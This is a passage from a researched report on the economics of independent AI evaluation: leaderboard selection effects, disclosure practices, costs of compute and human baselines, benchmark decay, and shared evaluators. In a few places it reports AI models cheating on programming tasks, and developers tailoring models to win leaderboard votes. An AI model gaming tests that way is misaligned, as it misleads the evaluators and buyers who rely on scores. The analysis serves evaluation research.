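| 50 | 2.25 | 25 |

A 22-point lead corresponds to winning about 53% of votes against an equally good model. This small advantage can move a model up several places when many models have similar scores.

Arena replied, correctly, that the two copies' scores were within the expected statistical noise, so the difference isn't evidence that Arena measures badly. But a developer that can choose between noisy scores benefits from such differences.

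The two sides also disagreed about the size of the gain. Singh and colleagues simulated it but reported inconsistent figures, with about 100 points from 10 variants in their summary and about 50 points from 20 in their main text. Under the formula, these figures imply a σ of about 65 and 27 respectively, far more than the voting error in their own experiment. The simulation assumed that the variants also differed in real ability, and Arena objected that the researchers had chosen the amount of variation arbitrarily. Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which implies a σ of about 5, and said the gain disappears as new votes come in.

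Real differences between variants add to the total gain, and that part remains after new votes come in. Suppose the true scores of a developer's 27 variants typically differ from their average by 20 points, and the voting error is 11 points. The combined spread is the square root of 20² + 11², or about 23, so the highest of the 27 scores will be about 46 points above average. Roughly 35 of those points reflect a better model and 11 reflect luck. Arena is right that this process helps developers find their best models. Singh and colleagues saw such a difference when they entered two versions of a larger Cohere model, which scored 1059 and 1097, although the margins of error were wide.

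However, a variant that is better at winning votes on Arena may be no better at anything else. Meta's high-ranking entry in April 2025 was an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick. Arena said in a statement, reproduced in Willison (2025), that Meta should have made clearer that it had customised this version to appeal to human voters. Arena then added Meta's public release of the model.

Private testing can also help a developer tailor its models to the leaderboard, because Arena shares conversations from the tests. When Singh and colleagues trained a model on data that was 70% from Arena, its win rate on ArenaHard, an automated test that resembles the leaderboard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena pointed out that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses a language model as the judge, so the result does not show how much a model would gain on the real leaderboard.

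Arena denied favouring large companies. It said that any developer could test as many variants as its capacity allowed, and that its rules on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* described anonymous testing of unreleased models. But Arena promised to state explicitly that developers could test several variants, so the earlier rules were evidently less clear on this point.

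LMArena (2025) made that permission explicit in the rules it published in September. It also marked the score of any model tested before release as preliminary until the model received enough new votes. Arena (2026) kept both rules in its April update. New votes should remove most of the luck from a winning score, although the preliminary score may attract the most attention.

Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to go further by publishing every score, including those of private variants, and by limiting how many variants a developer could test at once, suggesting a maximum of three. Under the April 2026 policy, Arena still reports anonymous results privately to the developer, which can withdraw a model before testing ends. Readers can allow for a score being the best of 27 only if they know how many variants were tested.

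The same problem could arise with independent evaluators if a developer hired several and published only the most favourable report. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contract terms to prevent this. A public register that listed each evaluation before testing began would also let readers see how many results were missing.

### What developers disclosed in 2025 and 2026

Outside evaluation results mostly reach the public through system cards, the documents that developers publish about new models. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues described this reporting as sparse and inconsistent, even between models from the same developer, and cited analyses suggesting that its quality had declined. OpenAI and Anthropic had continuing relationships with outside evaluators, while Meta, Mistral and xAI worked with them less consistently. Brundage and colleagues knew of no outside testing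 of Chinese systems before release.

Much of the information that would help readers interpret a missing result is also confidential. Developers negotiate a separate contract with each evaluator, and outsiders can rarely see what it allows the evaluator to publish. If an evaluator says nothing about a model, it may not have tested the model or it may have found something it cannot discuss, much like the situation Dye described. Developers also update their systems without giving evaluators early access to the new versions, so a published result may no longer apply to what customers are using.

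Some details are too dangerous to publish, but Brundage and colleagues judged that such reasons explain only part of the gap. Many of them work for organisations that evaluate AI systems and would benefit from more demand for evaluations, and they relied on their own experience where published evidence was lacking. Still, Bommasani and colleagues, who were advising California's governor, reached a similar conclusion in June 2025 and listed testing before release among the areas where the public had too little information.

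Developers' written safety policies give outsiders little to check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria drawn partly from aviation, nuclear power and other high-risk industries. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%. Much of the shortfall therefore concerns commitments that at least one competitor had already made.

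The policies were particularly weak on independent oversight. Seven of the 12 received no credit for internal audit, and most did not provide for a senior executive responsible for risk. Many used phrases such as "may consider" for important decisions like pausing development. Stelling and colleagues assessed companies' written commitments, and a company may do more or less than its policy says.

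The law may also give developers a reason to make vague promises. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own safety policy, and a developer that promises very little is less likely to do so. Similarly, a developer that never tests its models has no bad results to disclose.

### Developers' own reasons to test

Developers run many tests, largely because they need them to build a working product. Engineers can't fix a model that gives wrong answers or deletes users' files until they know when it does so. But they can fix it without telling anyone outside the company, so the need for a working product gives developers a reason to test but not to disclose the results.

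Brundage and colleagues identify several commercial reasons for developers to allow outside evaluation. An evaluation can find a fault before it causes an expensive accident, and it can reassure cautious customers such as banks and government agencies. It can also help a developer show in court that it took reasonable care. But liability can also discourage testing, since a report may later prove that the developer knew about a danger and released the system anyway.

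Concern for reputation gives developers only a limited incentive to test and disclose. The Three Mile Island accident set back the whole nuclear industry, including operators that had nothing to do with it. A careful AI developer likewise protects its competitors' reputations along with its own, and receives only part of the benefit. If buyers cannot check safety claims, a careless competitor can make the same claims at lower cost.

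Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models how far profit alone would lead companies to make AI safer. One provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. The provider first decides how much to spend on safety and then negotiates a fee with each firm. The firms can add safety training of their own before they compete for customers. Each firm's cost of serving a customer is

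c = a + b / nᵝ

where a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b measures how expensive its accidents are, n is the effective amount of safety training data, and β determines how quickly more data reduces accidents. If β is 0.5, halving the cost of accidents takes four times as much data.

Tsoy finds that competition generally makes the firms spend more on safety than would maximise their industry's combined profit. The provider may spend too little, because it has to share the benefit with its customers. For example, suppose safety work costing $3 million would save five firms $1 million each. If the provider can negotiate only half of those savings, it would receive $2.5 million, which is less than the work costs, so it won't do the work. A legal minimum for safety increases investment in the model, although a very strict one could slow adoption or drive the provider out of the market.

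These results concern common and fairly minor failures, such as offensive replies or bad legal advice, and Tsoy explicitly excludes catastrophic risks. Tsoy also assumes that firms know how much the provider has spent on safety when they negotiate the fee. Real customers seldom know this, which gives providers less reason to spend on safety.

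## What an evaluation costs

In the earlier examples, a careful test cost $400,000. Real evaluations cost from less than a dollar of computing to several hundred thousand dollars of skilled work, depending largely on which parts of an evaluation the evaluator has to pay for again each time.

| Part of the work | What it involves | When the evaluator pays |
|---|---|---|
| Building tasks | Writing questions or projects and a way to score them | Once per test, and again when models outgrow it |
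| Human baselines | Paying people to attempt the same tasks | Once per task |
| Test software | Connecting models to tasks and recording what they do | Once, plus upkeep |
| Security | Isolating the model, protecting test items and developers' secrets | Mostly once, with extra demands from some developers |
| Negotiating access | Contracts, confidentiality terms and accounts | Once per developer, with further talks for some models |
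| Drawing out full ability | Trying better tools, instructions and larger budgets | Once per model |
| Expert interpretation | Reading records of runs, finding faulty tasks and cheating, judging risk | Once per model, and more if there are more runs to read |
| Computing | Fees to the model's provider, or hire of processors | Every run |

Most published figures cover only computing, which is the easiest part to count because providers bill for it by the token.

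### Computing

The most detailed accounts of cost concern AI agents, systems that use tools to work through a task in many steps. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL), by Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), tested nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web browsing, science and customer service. Its 21,730 attempts at tasks cost about $40,000, an average of $1.84 each.

The cost of individual runs varied widely around that average. Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, analysed HAL's records after the leaderboard had grown to 242 runs, at a total cost of about $46,000. Running one agent on seven of the benchmarks typically cost about $800, but a single run of GAIA, a set of research questions for a general assistant, cost as much as $2,829. On a set of real software faults, one task cost between 8 cents and $32.

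More expensive runs did not always score higher. On a web-browsing benchmark, an agent using Claude Sonnet 4 cost $1,577 and completed 40% of the tasks, while one using GPT-5 cost $171 and completed 42%. The two agents also had different scaffolds, the programs that give a model its tools and instructions. Kapoor and colleagues left Claude Opus 4.1 out of this benchmark because they expected it to cost about $20,000, half the cost of the whole project.

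HAL's $40,000 mostly paid for a single attempt at each task. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), a review from the EvalEval Coalition of evaluation researchers, puts the cost of running everything eight times at about $320,000, which is simply the original figure multiplied by eight. Repeated runs help show how reliable an agent is. In one case the review cites, an agent's score fell from 60% on a single run to 25% when it had to succeed consistently over eight.

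Repeating an evaluation removes only some of the uncertainty in its result. Suppose a benchmark has 50 tasks and an agent has an even chance of completing each one. The score from one run has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, and averaging eight runs reduces it to 2.5. But if the agent always completes 25 of the tasks and never completes the rest, all eight runs give the same score, and the evaluator would learn more by adding tasks.

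Tests of research ability cost even more. In PaperBench, an agent must reproduce 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. According to Hugging Face, one evaluation costs about $9,500, including $1,320 for a language model to grade the work. Grading with a stronger model would cost about $830 per paper, or $16,600 in total, twice the cost of the agent's attempts.

None of these figures includes wages. The HAL paper has about 30 authors, and OpenAI gave the project free credits for testing its models.

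### Test software

Kapoor and colleagues report that setting up one benchmark could take a person-week. At $100 an hour, nine person-weeks would cost $36,000, nearly as much as all of HAL's computing. They also report that their shared software cut set-up from weeks to hours. The software shortens the evaluation itself from weeks to hours by running tasks in parallel on hundreds of virtual machines, although each task uses as much computing as before.

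Evaluators have to keep their software working. Several of HAL's agents stopped running when OpenAI removed a setting from its interface, and some providers replaced a model without notice with another version under the same name. The HAL team also paid for one agent's runs and then had to discard the results because the agent's instructions contained examples from the benchmark.

Changing software can also alter the scores. When METR moved from its own program to Inspect, a free one from the UK AI Security Institute, it ran five models on both. Two of them, GPT-4o and o3, scored significantly higher on the old program (METR, 2026). An evaluator that switches to shared software therefore has to rerun some old tests before it can compare new results with earlier ones.

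Hugging Face argues that much of the spending on computing is avoidable because developers, academics, auditors and journalists often pay for overlapping runs. These groups publish a score but not the record of what the model did, so nobody else can build on the work. HAL, by contrast, published all of its records.

### Shorter tests

Evaluators can save far more on question-and-answer tests than on tests of agents. HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), which Stanford researchers released in 2022, tested 30 models on 42 sets of exercises for roughly $100,000 in total. For models available through a paid service, the fees ranged from $85 to $10,926 per model. According to Hugging Face, a later analysis found that 100 to 200 times less computing would have produced nearly the same ranking. At that rate, the most expensive model would have cost between $55 and $109 to test.

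One way to shorten a test is to drop the questions that reveal least about the differences between models. If a fraction p of agents complete a task, a standard measure of how much the task reveals is

p × (1 − p)

The variance of a task's pass/fail results is 0.25 when half the agents succeed, but only about 0.05 when 95% do. Ndzomga therefore kept only the tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents had completed. This removed 44% to 70% of the tasks, making a test roughly two to three times cheaper. The best selection methods ranked 90% of pairs of agents correctly, even when the agents used an unfamiliar scaffold.

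However, the shortened tests were much worse at predicting an agent's actual score. A customer choosing between two products may need only the ranking, but an evaluator asking whether a model can carry out a cyberattack needs the score. The filter also removes the tasks that most agents fail, which may be the ones that matter most for severe risks. And someone must first run the full test on enough agents to learn which tasks to keep.

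### Drawing out a model's full ability

An evaluator can always give a model more time, better tools or another attempt, and the result may change. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, reports what these choices cost. Their test, which Epoch AI released on 1 September 2026, consists of 68 mathematical conjectures that were all unsettled in August. A model must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

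In the official run, each of five models had one attempt per conjecture, which ended when the model had spent $300 or worked for 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra settled two conjectures and the other four models settled none. Adamczewski and Bloom put the cost of the run at roughly $20,000. This figure appears to cover Astra alone, since one model's 68 attempts would cost $20,400 at the $300 limit.

The actual bill was probably higher. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so Epoch tracked spending using an older model's prices, which turned out to be about half of Astra's. Astra's unsuccessful attempts had actually cost between $545 and $572 each, which implies a total of about $37,000. Epoch corrected the score by excluding a third solution that had cost $405.

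Epoch then made further attempts with larger budgets and different set-ups, which brought the number of settled conjectures to five and the total computing cost to more than $220,000. The official run cost about $10,000 per solution, and the whole effort cost $44,000 per solution. Another 172 attempts, spread over 56 conjectures, settled nothing.

A fixed budget makes comparisons between models fair, but it can understate what a model can do. Astra never settled three of the five conjectures for less than $300. An evaluator looking for dangerous abilities faces the same problem, since a determined criminal or government might spend far more than the test allowed. No budget entirely rules out the possibility that a model would succeed with more money, so a finding that it failed means little unless the evaluator also reports how much it spent.

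### Human baselines

Paying a person to attempt a task usually costs much more than running a model on it. Redwood Research estimates that leading models complete tasks at their 50% time horizon for roughly 3% of what a person would cost. But an evaluator can reuse the same human baseline for every model it tests. If it runs each model eight times per task, as METR did, the computing cost for about four models equals the cost of one person's attempt.

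For its main set of tasks, METR drew these baselines from more than 800 attempts by skilled professionals, who worked for 2,529 hours in total (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*). They had an average of about five years' relevant experience in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. METR generally gives people the same instructions and tools as the AI agents and asks them to work as fast as they can (METR, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*).

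METR bases a task's length only on how long people take in successful attempts. On the two collections of longer tasks, people succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts, so METR paid for about two attempts for each time it could use.

METR's job advertisement *Contractor Software Engineers* offered $100 an hour plus bonuses of up to $150 an hour. If METR paid those rates throughout, the 2,529 hours cost between $253,000 and $632,000, excluding recruitment and checking the work. This is at least six times what HAL spent on computing.

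Long tasks are the hardest to measure. In January 2026, METR's enlarged suite contained 31 tasks that take a person eight hours or more, but METR had measured human times for only five of them and relied on estimates for the other 26. If an attempt took 16 hours on average and half the attempts failed, timing three successful attempts at each of those 26 tasks would take about 2,500 more hours of work, as many as the entire original set took.

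People may also give up before they finish. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* reports that the people METR timed were mostly cut off at eight hours and had an incentive to drop tasks when they were making no progress. A task that takes 20 hours would then rarely produce a successful time. METR's figures for the newest models depend most on these long tasks, so those figures rely largely on estimates of how long people would take.

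The cost of baselines also influences what METR tests. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's explanation that very few of its tasks punish a single mistake, partly because such tasks would make baselines more expensive. Having so few of them adds to the gap between METR's tasks and messier real work.

An evaluator must also decide whose working time to measure. When Kwa and colleagues compared people on a small set of METR's own programming problems, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. The AI agents' results fitted the contractors' times better. A model that can do work that takes a contractor a day may therefore replace only an hour or two of a maintainer's work.

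Other evaluators have needed separate funding for human baselines. In March 2025, Epoch received $70,000 to improve its FrontierMath benchmark, partly by holding a tournament for human mathematicians (Good Ventures, *Epoch AI — FrontierMath Benchmark Improvements*, 2025).

### Scarce expert judgement

As models improve, evaluators need harder tasks, and fewer people can write them. Epoch AI says its main cost for a benchmark of open mathematical problems is paying mathematicians to write the problems and the programs that check the answers.

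Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, model how this affects costs. The usefulness of a test item is

d = φ(θ − c) × (1 − z)

where θ is the item's difficulty, c is the ability of the best models, and z is the extent to which developers or their models already know the item. The function φ is largest when difficulty and ability match. An item that every leading model can solve therefore reveals little about their differences, and so does one that none of them can solve. As c rises, evaluators must keep replacing easy items with harder ones. Esposito and Zhang assume that the cost of an item rises ever more steeply with its difficulty, because the necessary experts are so rare.

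The evidence is pay data on more than 1,000 lawyers, doctors, engineers and finance professionals who did AI training and evaluation work through micro1, which supplies such labour. On average they earned 15% to 25% more per hour than in their main jobs, and those in the top quarter for task difficulty and scarce credentials earned 35% to 50% more. This shows that difficult work pays more, but a 50% premium would not by itself make tests unaffordable. The data do not measure how many hours a hard test item takes to write or how quickly that number is growing. micro1 also has an interest in showing that expert labour is scarce.

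FrontierMath Erdős avoids part of this cost. Its conjectures already existed, so Bloom only had to choose them. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) explains that a Google project had already translated 50 of the 68 into Lean, and that an existing program checks the proofs. By contrast, First Proof, a competition that accepts proofs in ordinary language, needed 30 expert referees for 39 submissions and needs new reviews for every system it tests.

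Few other fields have both a supply of unsolved problems and an automatic way to check answers. No comparable program can check whether a model's advice on handling a pathogen would work in a laboratory, so evaluators in that field still need specialists to write the tasks and judge the answers.

### How tests lose their value

An evaluator can spread the cost of building a test over every model it tests, but only while the test still distinguishes between them. The average cost per model is

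B / n + v

where B is the cost of building the test, n is the number of models tested before it stops being useful, and v is the cost of testing one more. If a test costs $500,000 to build and $5,000 to run, the average is $15,000 for 50 models but $55,000 for 10.

By January 2026, METR had used its original suite, published in March 2025, to estimate the time horizons of 33 models. The human baselines therefore cost an estimated $8,000 to $19,000 per model, and would have cost $25,000 to $63,000 per model if METR had used the suite on only 10.

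METR then replaced the suite with a larger one, adding 73 tasks, removing 15 and revising 53. Most of the old work stayed in use. But METR acknowledged that even the new suite had relatively few tasks that the latest models could not do. Easy tasks no longer help much to distinguish those models, even if METR paid a lot to measure how long people take to do them.

FrontierMath Erdős lost value even faster. All 68 conjectures were open in August 2026, but by 29 October people and AI systems had settled 17 of them, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of these solutions came from OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs that month. Epoch can still use the full set to test models trained before the solutions appeared. For later models, it plans to leave out any conjecture whose solution might have been in their training data.

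That would leave 51 of the original 68. If preparing the test had cost $102,000, the cost per usable conjecture would have risen from $1,500 to $2,000 in less than three months. The remaining conjectures are probably also harder, so more models may score zero, as four of the five did in September. The test could not rank those models, though it could still detect a breakthrough.

### Who lacks the means to evaluate

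In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) say an evaluator needs computing power, access to models, test data, software, funding, and agreements that keep all of these available. They examined 12 African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025 and three joint exercises by government AI safety institutes.

The African projects often had expertise but lacked secure resources. One benchmark of African languages relied on five short-term sources of computing, each requiring a separate application. None of the five projects that measured models' general abilities documented access to computing beyond the current project. Free credits lower an evaluator's costs, but a provider can let them expire just when a new model needs testing.

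Money for processors was not always the main obstacle. A grant paid for the roughly 20 hours of processor time that a Ugandan group used to complete one study. A Spanish-led study used medical scans from hospitals in five African countries and ran on a single consumer-grade processor. African staff collected the images but did not design the evaluation or analyse the results. Adan and colleagues attribute this to a lack of local expertise, institutional capacity and authority over the evaluation.

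The joint exercises divided the work similarly. In 2025, Kenya's institute wrote new tasks on fraud and impersonation, but the published records do not show it running any models. Singapore and the UK led the exercise and its main tests. The automated scoring was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and an institute that can't run or change the tests can do little to correct such faults.

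National wealth does not fully explain who runs the models, since Canada's institute has no documented model runs either. The records also don't show whether Kenya and Canada wanted a larger role. Adan and colleagues found that only two of the African projects had a high degree of independence, and both controlled their resources as well as the design. They acknowledge that this result follows partly from their definition of independence, which includes being able to run and repeat the tests.

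## Whether evaluating many developers lowers costs

An evaluator that has built a test for one developer's models can reuse it on another's. If its average cost falls as it does more evaluations of the same kind, it has economies of scale. If it saves money by combining different evaluations, such as a cybersecurity test and a biology test under one contract, it has economies of scope. Both savings depend on how much work the evaluator must repeat for each developer.

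### Average cost per developer

The average cost of evaluating one developer is

F / n + a + r

where F is the cost of building the test, n is the number of developers, a is the cost of arranging access and security with each of them, and r is the cost of running the test and interpreting the results.

In this illustration, two evaluations would each cost $700,000 for a single developer. One is a capability test that runs a model on a large set of new tasks, and most of the money is spent on writing the tasks and measuring human baselines. The other is a safety review of a developer's internal procedures, and most of the money is spent on negotiating access, reading documents and interviewing staff.

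| | Capability test | Safety review |
|---|---|---|
| Building the test (F) | $600,000 | $100,000 |
| Access and security (a) | $40,000 | $350,000 |
| Running and interpreting (r) | $60,000 | $250,000 |
| Average cost, 1 developer | $700,000 | $700,000 |
| Average cost, 3 developers | $300,000 | $633,000 |
| Average cost, 10 developers | $160,000 | $610,000 |

When one evaluator covers ten developers, the average cost falls by 77% for the capability test but only 13% for the safety review. Ten separate teams would spend a total of $7 million on either type of evaluation. One evaluator could do all ten capability tests for $1.6 million, but all ten safety reviews would cost $6.1 million.

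A developer that tests its own models has no access to negotiate. Sharing an outside evaluator is therefore cheaper than testing in-house only if

F × (1 − 1/n) > a

With ten developers, sharing the cost of building the capability test saves each of them $540,000, far more than the $40,000 that access costs. For the safety review, sharing saves each developer only $90,000, while access costs $350,000. A developer would have to pay extra for the outside review, mainly in return for independence.

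Large developers also have economies of scale. A developer that ran the capability test on ten of its models would pay $60,000 per model to build the test and $60,000 to run it. An evaluator serving ten such developers, with one access agreement for each, could do the same work for $70,000 per model. The saving would be 42% rather than 77%.

Running costs limit the saving further. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen sharply, but the cost of benchmarking has stayed constant or risen, probably because people want to test better models, which are larger and reason at greater length. The finding excludes newer tests of agents, which cost even more. If the running cost of the capability test rose tenfold to $600,000, sharing the test among ten developers would still save each one $540,000, but this would be only 44% of the total cost.

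Access costs could instead fall. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes solid academic agreement that secure facilities and procedures can give outsiders deeper access with limited risk to developers' secrets. It also describes a gap between what is possible and what anyone has put into practice. If a shared facility that cost $250,000 to set up replaced $250,000 of the access cost at each developer, the average cost of ten safety reviews would fall from $610,000 to $385,000. An evaluator can also spread access costs by doing several reviews under one agreement. With four reviews, access would cost $87,500 per review.

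Nobody appears to have measured economies of scale or scope among AI evaluators. Measuring them well would require tracking all of an evaluator's costs, including wages and legal fees, as it took on more developers without becoming less thorough. Published figures mostly cover computing costs, which are part of r and do not fall as n rises. The argument for large savings therefore rests on the structure of the costs, and the size of the savings is unknown.

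### One monitor for many users

A shared evaluator can also spare users from checking the same developer separately. Delegated monitoring means having one agent check a party on behalf of many, and its standard model concerns banks. *Financial Intermediation and Delegated Monitoring* (Diamond, 1984) explained why savers might lend through a bank rather than directly to businesses.

Suppose m users would each have to spend K to check a developer, and going without any check would cost them S in total. Delegating the job costs K plus D, where D is the extra cost of making sure that the monitor does its work and reports honestly. Delegation pays if

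K + D < mK and K + D < S

In the earlier example, a $400,000 test was worth $20,000 to each of 100 users. None of them would run it alone, so the realistic alternative to delegation is no test, which loses them $2 million in value, rather than 100 separate tests costing $40 million. Delegation is therefore worthwhile only if D is less than $1.6 million.

*Financial Intermediation as Delegated Monitoring* (Diamond 1996) uses an example to show how a bank keeps down D, the cost of delegating monitoring. A business needs $1 million from 10,000 savers who have $100 each. Its project has an 80% chance of returning $1.4 million and otherwise returns $1 million, but only the owner sees which. The owner could therefore claim the lower return and keep the difference. To prevent this, the savers demand a fixed repayment of $1.3125 million and shut the business down if it pays less. This gives them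 the 5% average return they require, but it also destroys a $1 million project one time in five, an expected loss of $200,000.

Monitoring would avoid that loss, because a lender who could see that the project had returned only $1 million would accept $1 million. Monitoring costs $200 per lender, so 10,000 savers would spend $2 million. A banker could monitor the project once for $200, but the savers cannot see whether the banker has done so. Diamond's solution is to treat the banker like the business. The bank promises its depositors a fixed sum, and they shut it down if it does not pay.

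With a single loan, this achieves nothing, because the bank has to promise more than $1 million and so fails whenever the business does badly. With two loans whose results are independent, the bank can charge each business enough for a good loan to cover a bad one. It then fails only when both businesses do badly, which has a 4% probability. The businesses benefit too, since their interest rate falls from 31.25% to 18.875%.

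Diamond puts the cost of this arrangement at about $141,000 per business. Most of that is the loss when the bank fails and the profit that gives the banker a reason to monitor. The figure appears to include the loss on both projects for each business. Dividing the loss between the two businesses gives about $101,000 each. Either amount is less than the $200,000 that monitoring saves.

D falls as the bank adds independent loans, because a large share of them becomes less likely to default at once. Suppose a bank fails only if more than half its borrowers default, and each has a 20% chance of defaulting. Its chance of failure is 20% with one borrower, 4% with two, 0.6% with ten and less than 0.1% with twenty. As the number of loans keeps growing, D approaches zero, leaving only the $200 for monitoring.

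An AI evaluator is closer to what Dowd (1996), in *Broker Intermediaries*, calls a broker than to Diamond's bank. A broker sells information without holding the assets concerned, as credit-rating agencies and auditors do. A bank that monitors badly runs out of money to pay its depositors, so they notice, but an evaluator can test badly and still pay all its bills without users ever finding out.

Evaluators therefore need another way to prove that they have done the work, and serving many developers can make that proof cheaper. Suppose an auditor repeats two evaluations, chosen at random after the evaluator has finished, at $100,000 each. This adds $100,000 per developer if the evaluator has tested two developers, but only $20,000 if it has tested ten. If the evaluator had cut corners on five of the ten, the auditor would have a 78% chance of picking at least one of those five.

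Such an audit reduces D by catching careless mistakes, but it would miss a flaw in the method, because repeating the test would give the same wrong answer.

### Groups of information producers

Ramakrishnan and Thakor (1984), in *Information Reliability and a Theory of Financial Intermediation*, asked when information producers benefit from forming a coalition. They found that coalitions can improve welfare when some people know more than others and the information produced to close the gap may be unreliable. Their explanation does not depend on the usual argument that intermediaries save on transaction costs.

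The lecture notes *Banks as Information Producers* explain the result by how errors average out. If specialists each judge a different borrower and their errors are independent, the error in their average assessment shrinks as the group grows. If ten assessments are each typically off by 10 points, their average is typically off by only about 3 points.

This helps depositors, who have a claim on all the loans together. It does much less for a hospital buying one AI system, because the error in that system's score is still 10 points. A government estimating how capable leading models are in general is more like a depositor.

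*Moral Hazard and Information Sharing* (Millon and Thakor, 1985) added a reason for coalitions that suits AI evaluation better. In its model, screeners certify what firms are worth, and their pay depends on a later, imperfect check of their information, so a careful screener can still earn little because of bad luck. Forming an agency lets screeners pool this risk and share what they learn.

Millon and Thakor found that pooling risk is not enough to justify forming an agency, even when screeners dislike risk and their risks are independent. The agency must also benefit from shared information. A likely reason is that pooling weakens each screener's incentive to be careful. If careful work raises a screener's expected pay by $20,000, a screener who shares all income equally with nine others keeps only $2,000 of the increase.

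In AI evaluation, that benefit could be considerable. Staff who have learned to recognise one model's way of cheating on a programming task can look for it in the next developer's model. The same tasks, scoring programs and instructions for drawing out a model's ability may also work on both. An AI evaluator may therefore spend less on testing its tenth developer than its first, unlike in Diamond's model, where each borrower costs the same to monitor.

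### When one method is wrong about everyone

Diamond's result depends on independent risks, and he warns that in practice borrowers tend to default together. AI evaluators have a similar problem when they apply one method to every developer, because a flaw in that method can distort all of their results.

Suppose ten developers' systems all have a dangerous ability, and each test has a 5% chance of containing a flaw that hides it. If ten evaluators each test one system using unrelated tests, there is a 40% chance that at least one system wrongly passes, but almost no chance that all ten do. If a single evaluator uses the same test on every system, there is a 5% chance that all ten wrongly pass. The expected number of wrong passes is 0.5 in both cases.

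However, separate tests make the error easier to notice. If nine systems fail and one passes, somebody will probably recheck the odd result, whereas governments and customers may take it as good news if all ten pass.

Real tests have contained flaws of this kind. Hugging Face cites a finding that an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the original airline tasks in τ-bench, a customer-service test for AI agents. Any developer's model could have gained points from those tasks without skill. On two other benchmarks, faults in the test environment occurred in roughly 40% of runs. An evaluator that used such an environment for every developer would risk underestimating all of their models.

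A second evaluator with a different method offers some protection. If two unrelated tests each have a 5% chance of missing the ability, both miss it 0.25% of the time. In the earlier example, having two evaluators run their own capability tests for all ten developers would cost $3.2 million, twice as much as one evaluator but less than half the cost of ten separate teams.

Unrelated methods may be hard to find, because evaluators borrow one another's tasks and software, and many of their staff have similar training. If there were a 2% chance that both tests contained the same flaw, the second test could not bring the risk below 2%. Paying for a different approach may therefore be worth more than paying for another evaluator.

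### Comparing developers fairly

Using one method for every developer makes the results comparable, which would be a benefit even if it saved no money. Dave and colleagues note that several kinds of user rely on the same published scores, so all of them gain when those scores mean the same thing for each developer.

A score can be written as

score = ability + method error + individual error

where the method error is the same for every system that takes the test, and the individual error is different for each one. When a user subtracts one system's score from another's on the same test, the method error cancels out.

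Suppose the method error is typically 5 points and the individual error 2 points. If different evaluators test two systems with unrelated methods, the difference between the scores has a typical error of 7.6 points. If one evaluator tests both, that error is 2.8 points. If one system is truly 5 points better, using one evaluator raises a buyer's chance of choosing it from about 74% to 96%, assuming normally distributed errors.

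Sharing a method does not make either score more accurate on its own, and each still has a typical error of 5.4 points. The method error does not cancel when a government checks whether one system has crossed a danger threshold. A single evaluator is therefore more useful to customers choosing between products than to officials looking for severe risks.

Method errors also cancel out only when they affect all systems equally. A test program that suits one developer's models will favour that developer even if the evaluator applies it consistently.

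### What limits the savings

Confidentiality can prevent an evaluator from reusing what it learns. A developer that shares an unreleased model or an internal safety report will usually want it kept from competitors. If the contract also covers the methods the evaluator worked out during the evaluation, the evaluator has to work them out again for the next developer, perhaps with separate staff. If $200,000 of the $600,000 spent on building the capability test had to be spent separately for each developer, the average cost per developer, across ten developers, would rise from $160,000 to $340,000. Such restrictions would also remove much of the shared information that Millon and Thakor's argument for agencies depends on.

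Placing evaluators inside one company has a similar effect. They may see far more than outsiders, but their knowledge of its systems and staff is of little use elsewhere, and their contract may forbid them to use it. Diamond argues that American laws against banking across state lines made banks riskier and delegation more expensive because they stopped banks from spreading their loans. Evaluators confined to one developer also depend entirely on its cooperation.

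Large savings encourage concentration among evaluators. In the capability example, testing a first developer would cost a newcomer $700,000, while an established evaluator with ten developers would spend an average of $160,000 per developer. The established evaluator could therefore charge well above its costs without attracting competition. If it then lost its funding or reputation, no other evaluator would be ready to replace it.

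An evaluator gets most of the saving long before it has the whole market, though. Going from one developer to three cuts the average cost per developer by $400,000, but going from ten to twenty cuts it by only $30,000. Two evaluators with five developers each would have an average cost of $220,000. This split costs $600,000 more in total than giving all ten developers to one evaluator, which is the cost of building a second test.

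A small group of evaluators may also overlook risks that others would notice. Bommasani and colleagues count diversity among the main strengths of outside evaluation, since developers often come from different places and backgrounds than the people AI harms most. They add that thousands of individuals are willing to look for risks, far more than developers or contractors employ. A central evaluator with a standard set of tests would make little use of these individuals.

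In *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI* (2023), Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues listed the six known outside evaluators of large-scale AI risks as of September 2023 and found little diversity among them. They judged that only the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, had a strong record of objective research. Among the other five, those that tested leading models had close ties to the developers. They warned that such ties could lead evaluators to neglect some risks, including the concentration of economic and political power.

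Having more evaluators also creates a risk that developers will choose the least demanding one. If a licence required approval from any one accredited evaluator, those with lower standards would attract more customers. Gruetzemacher and colleagues therefore wanted a variety of evaluators, with some coordination of who tests whom.

### Sharing costs between separate evaluators

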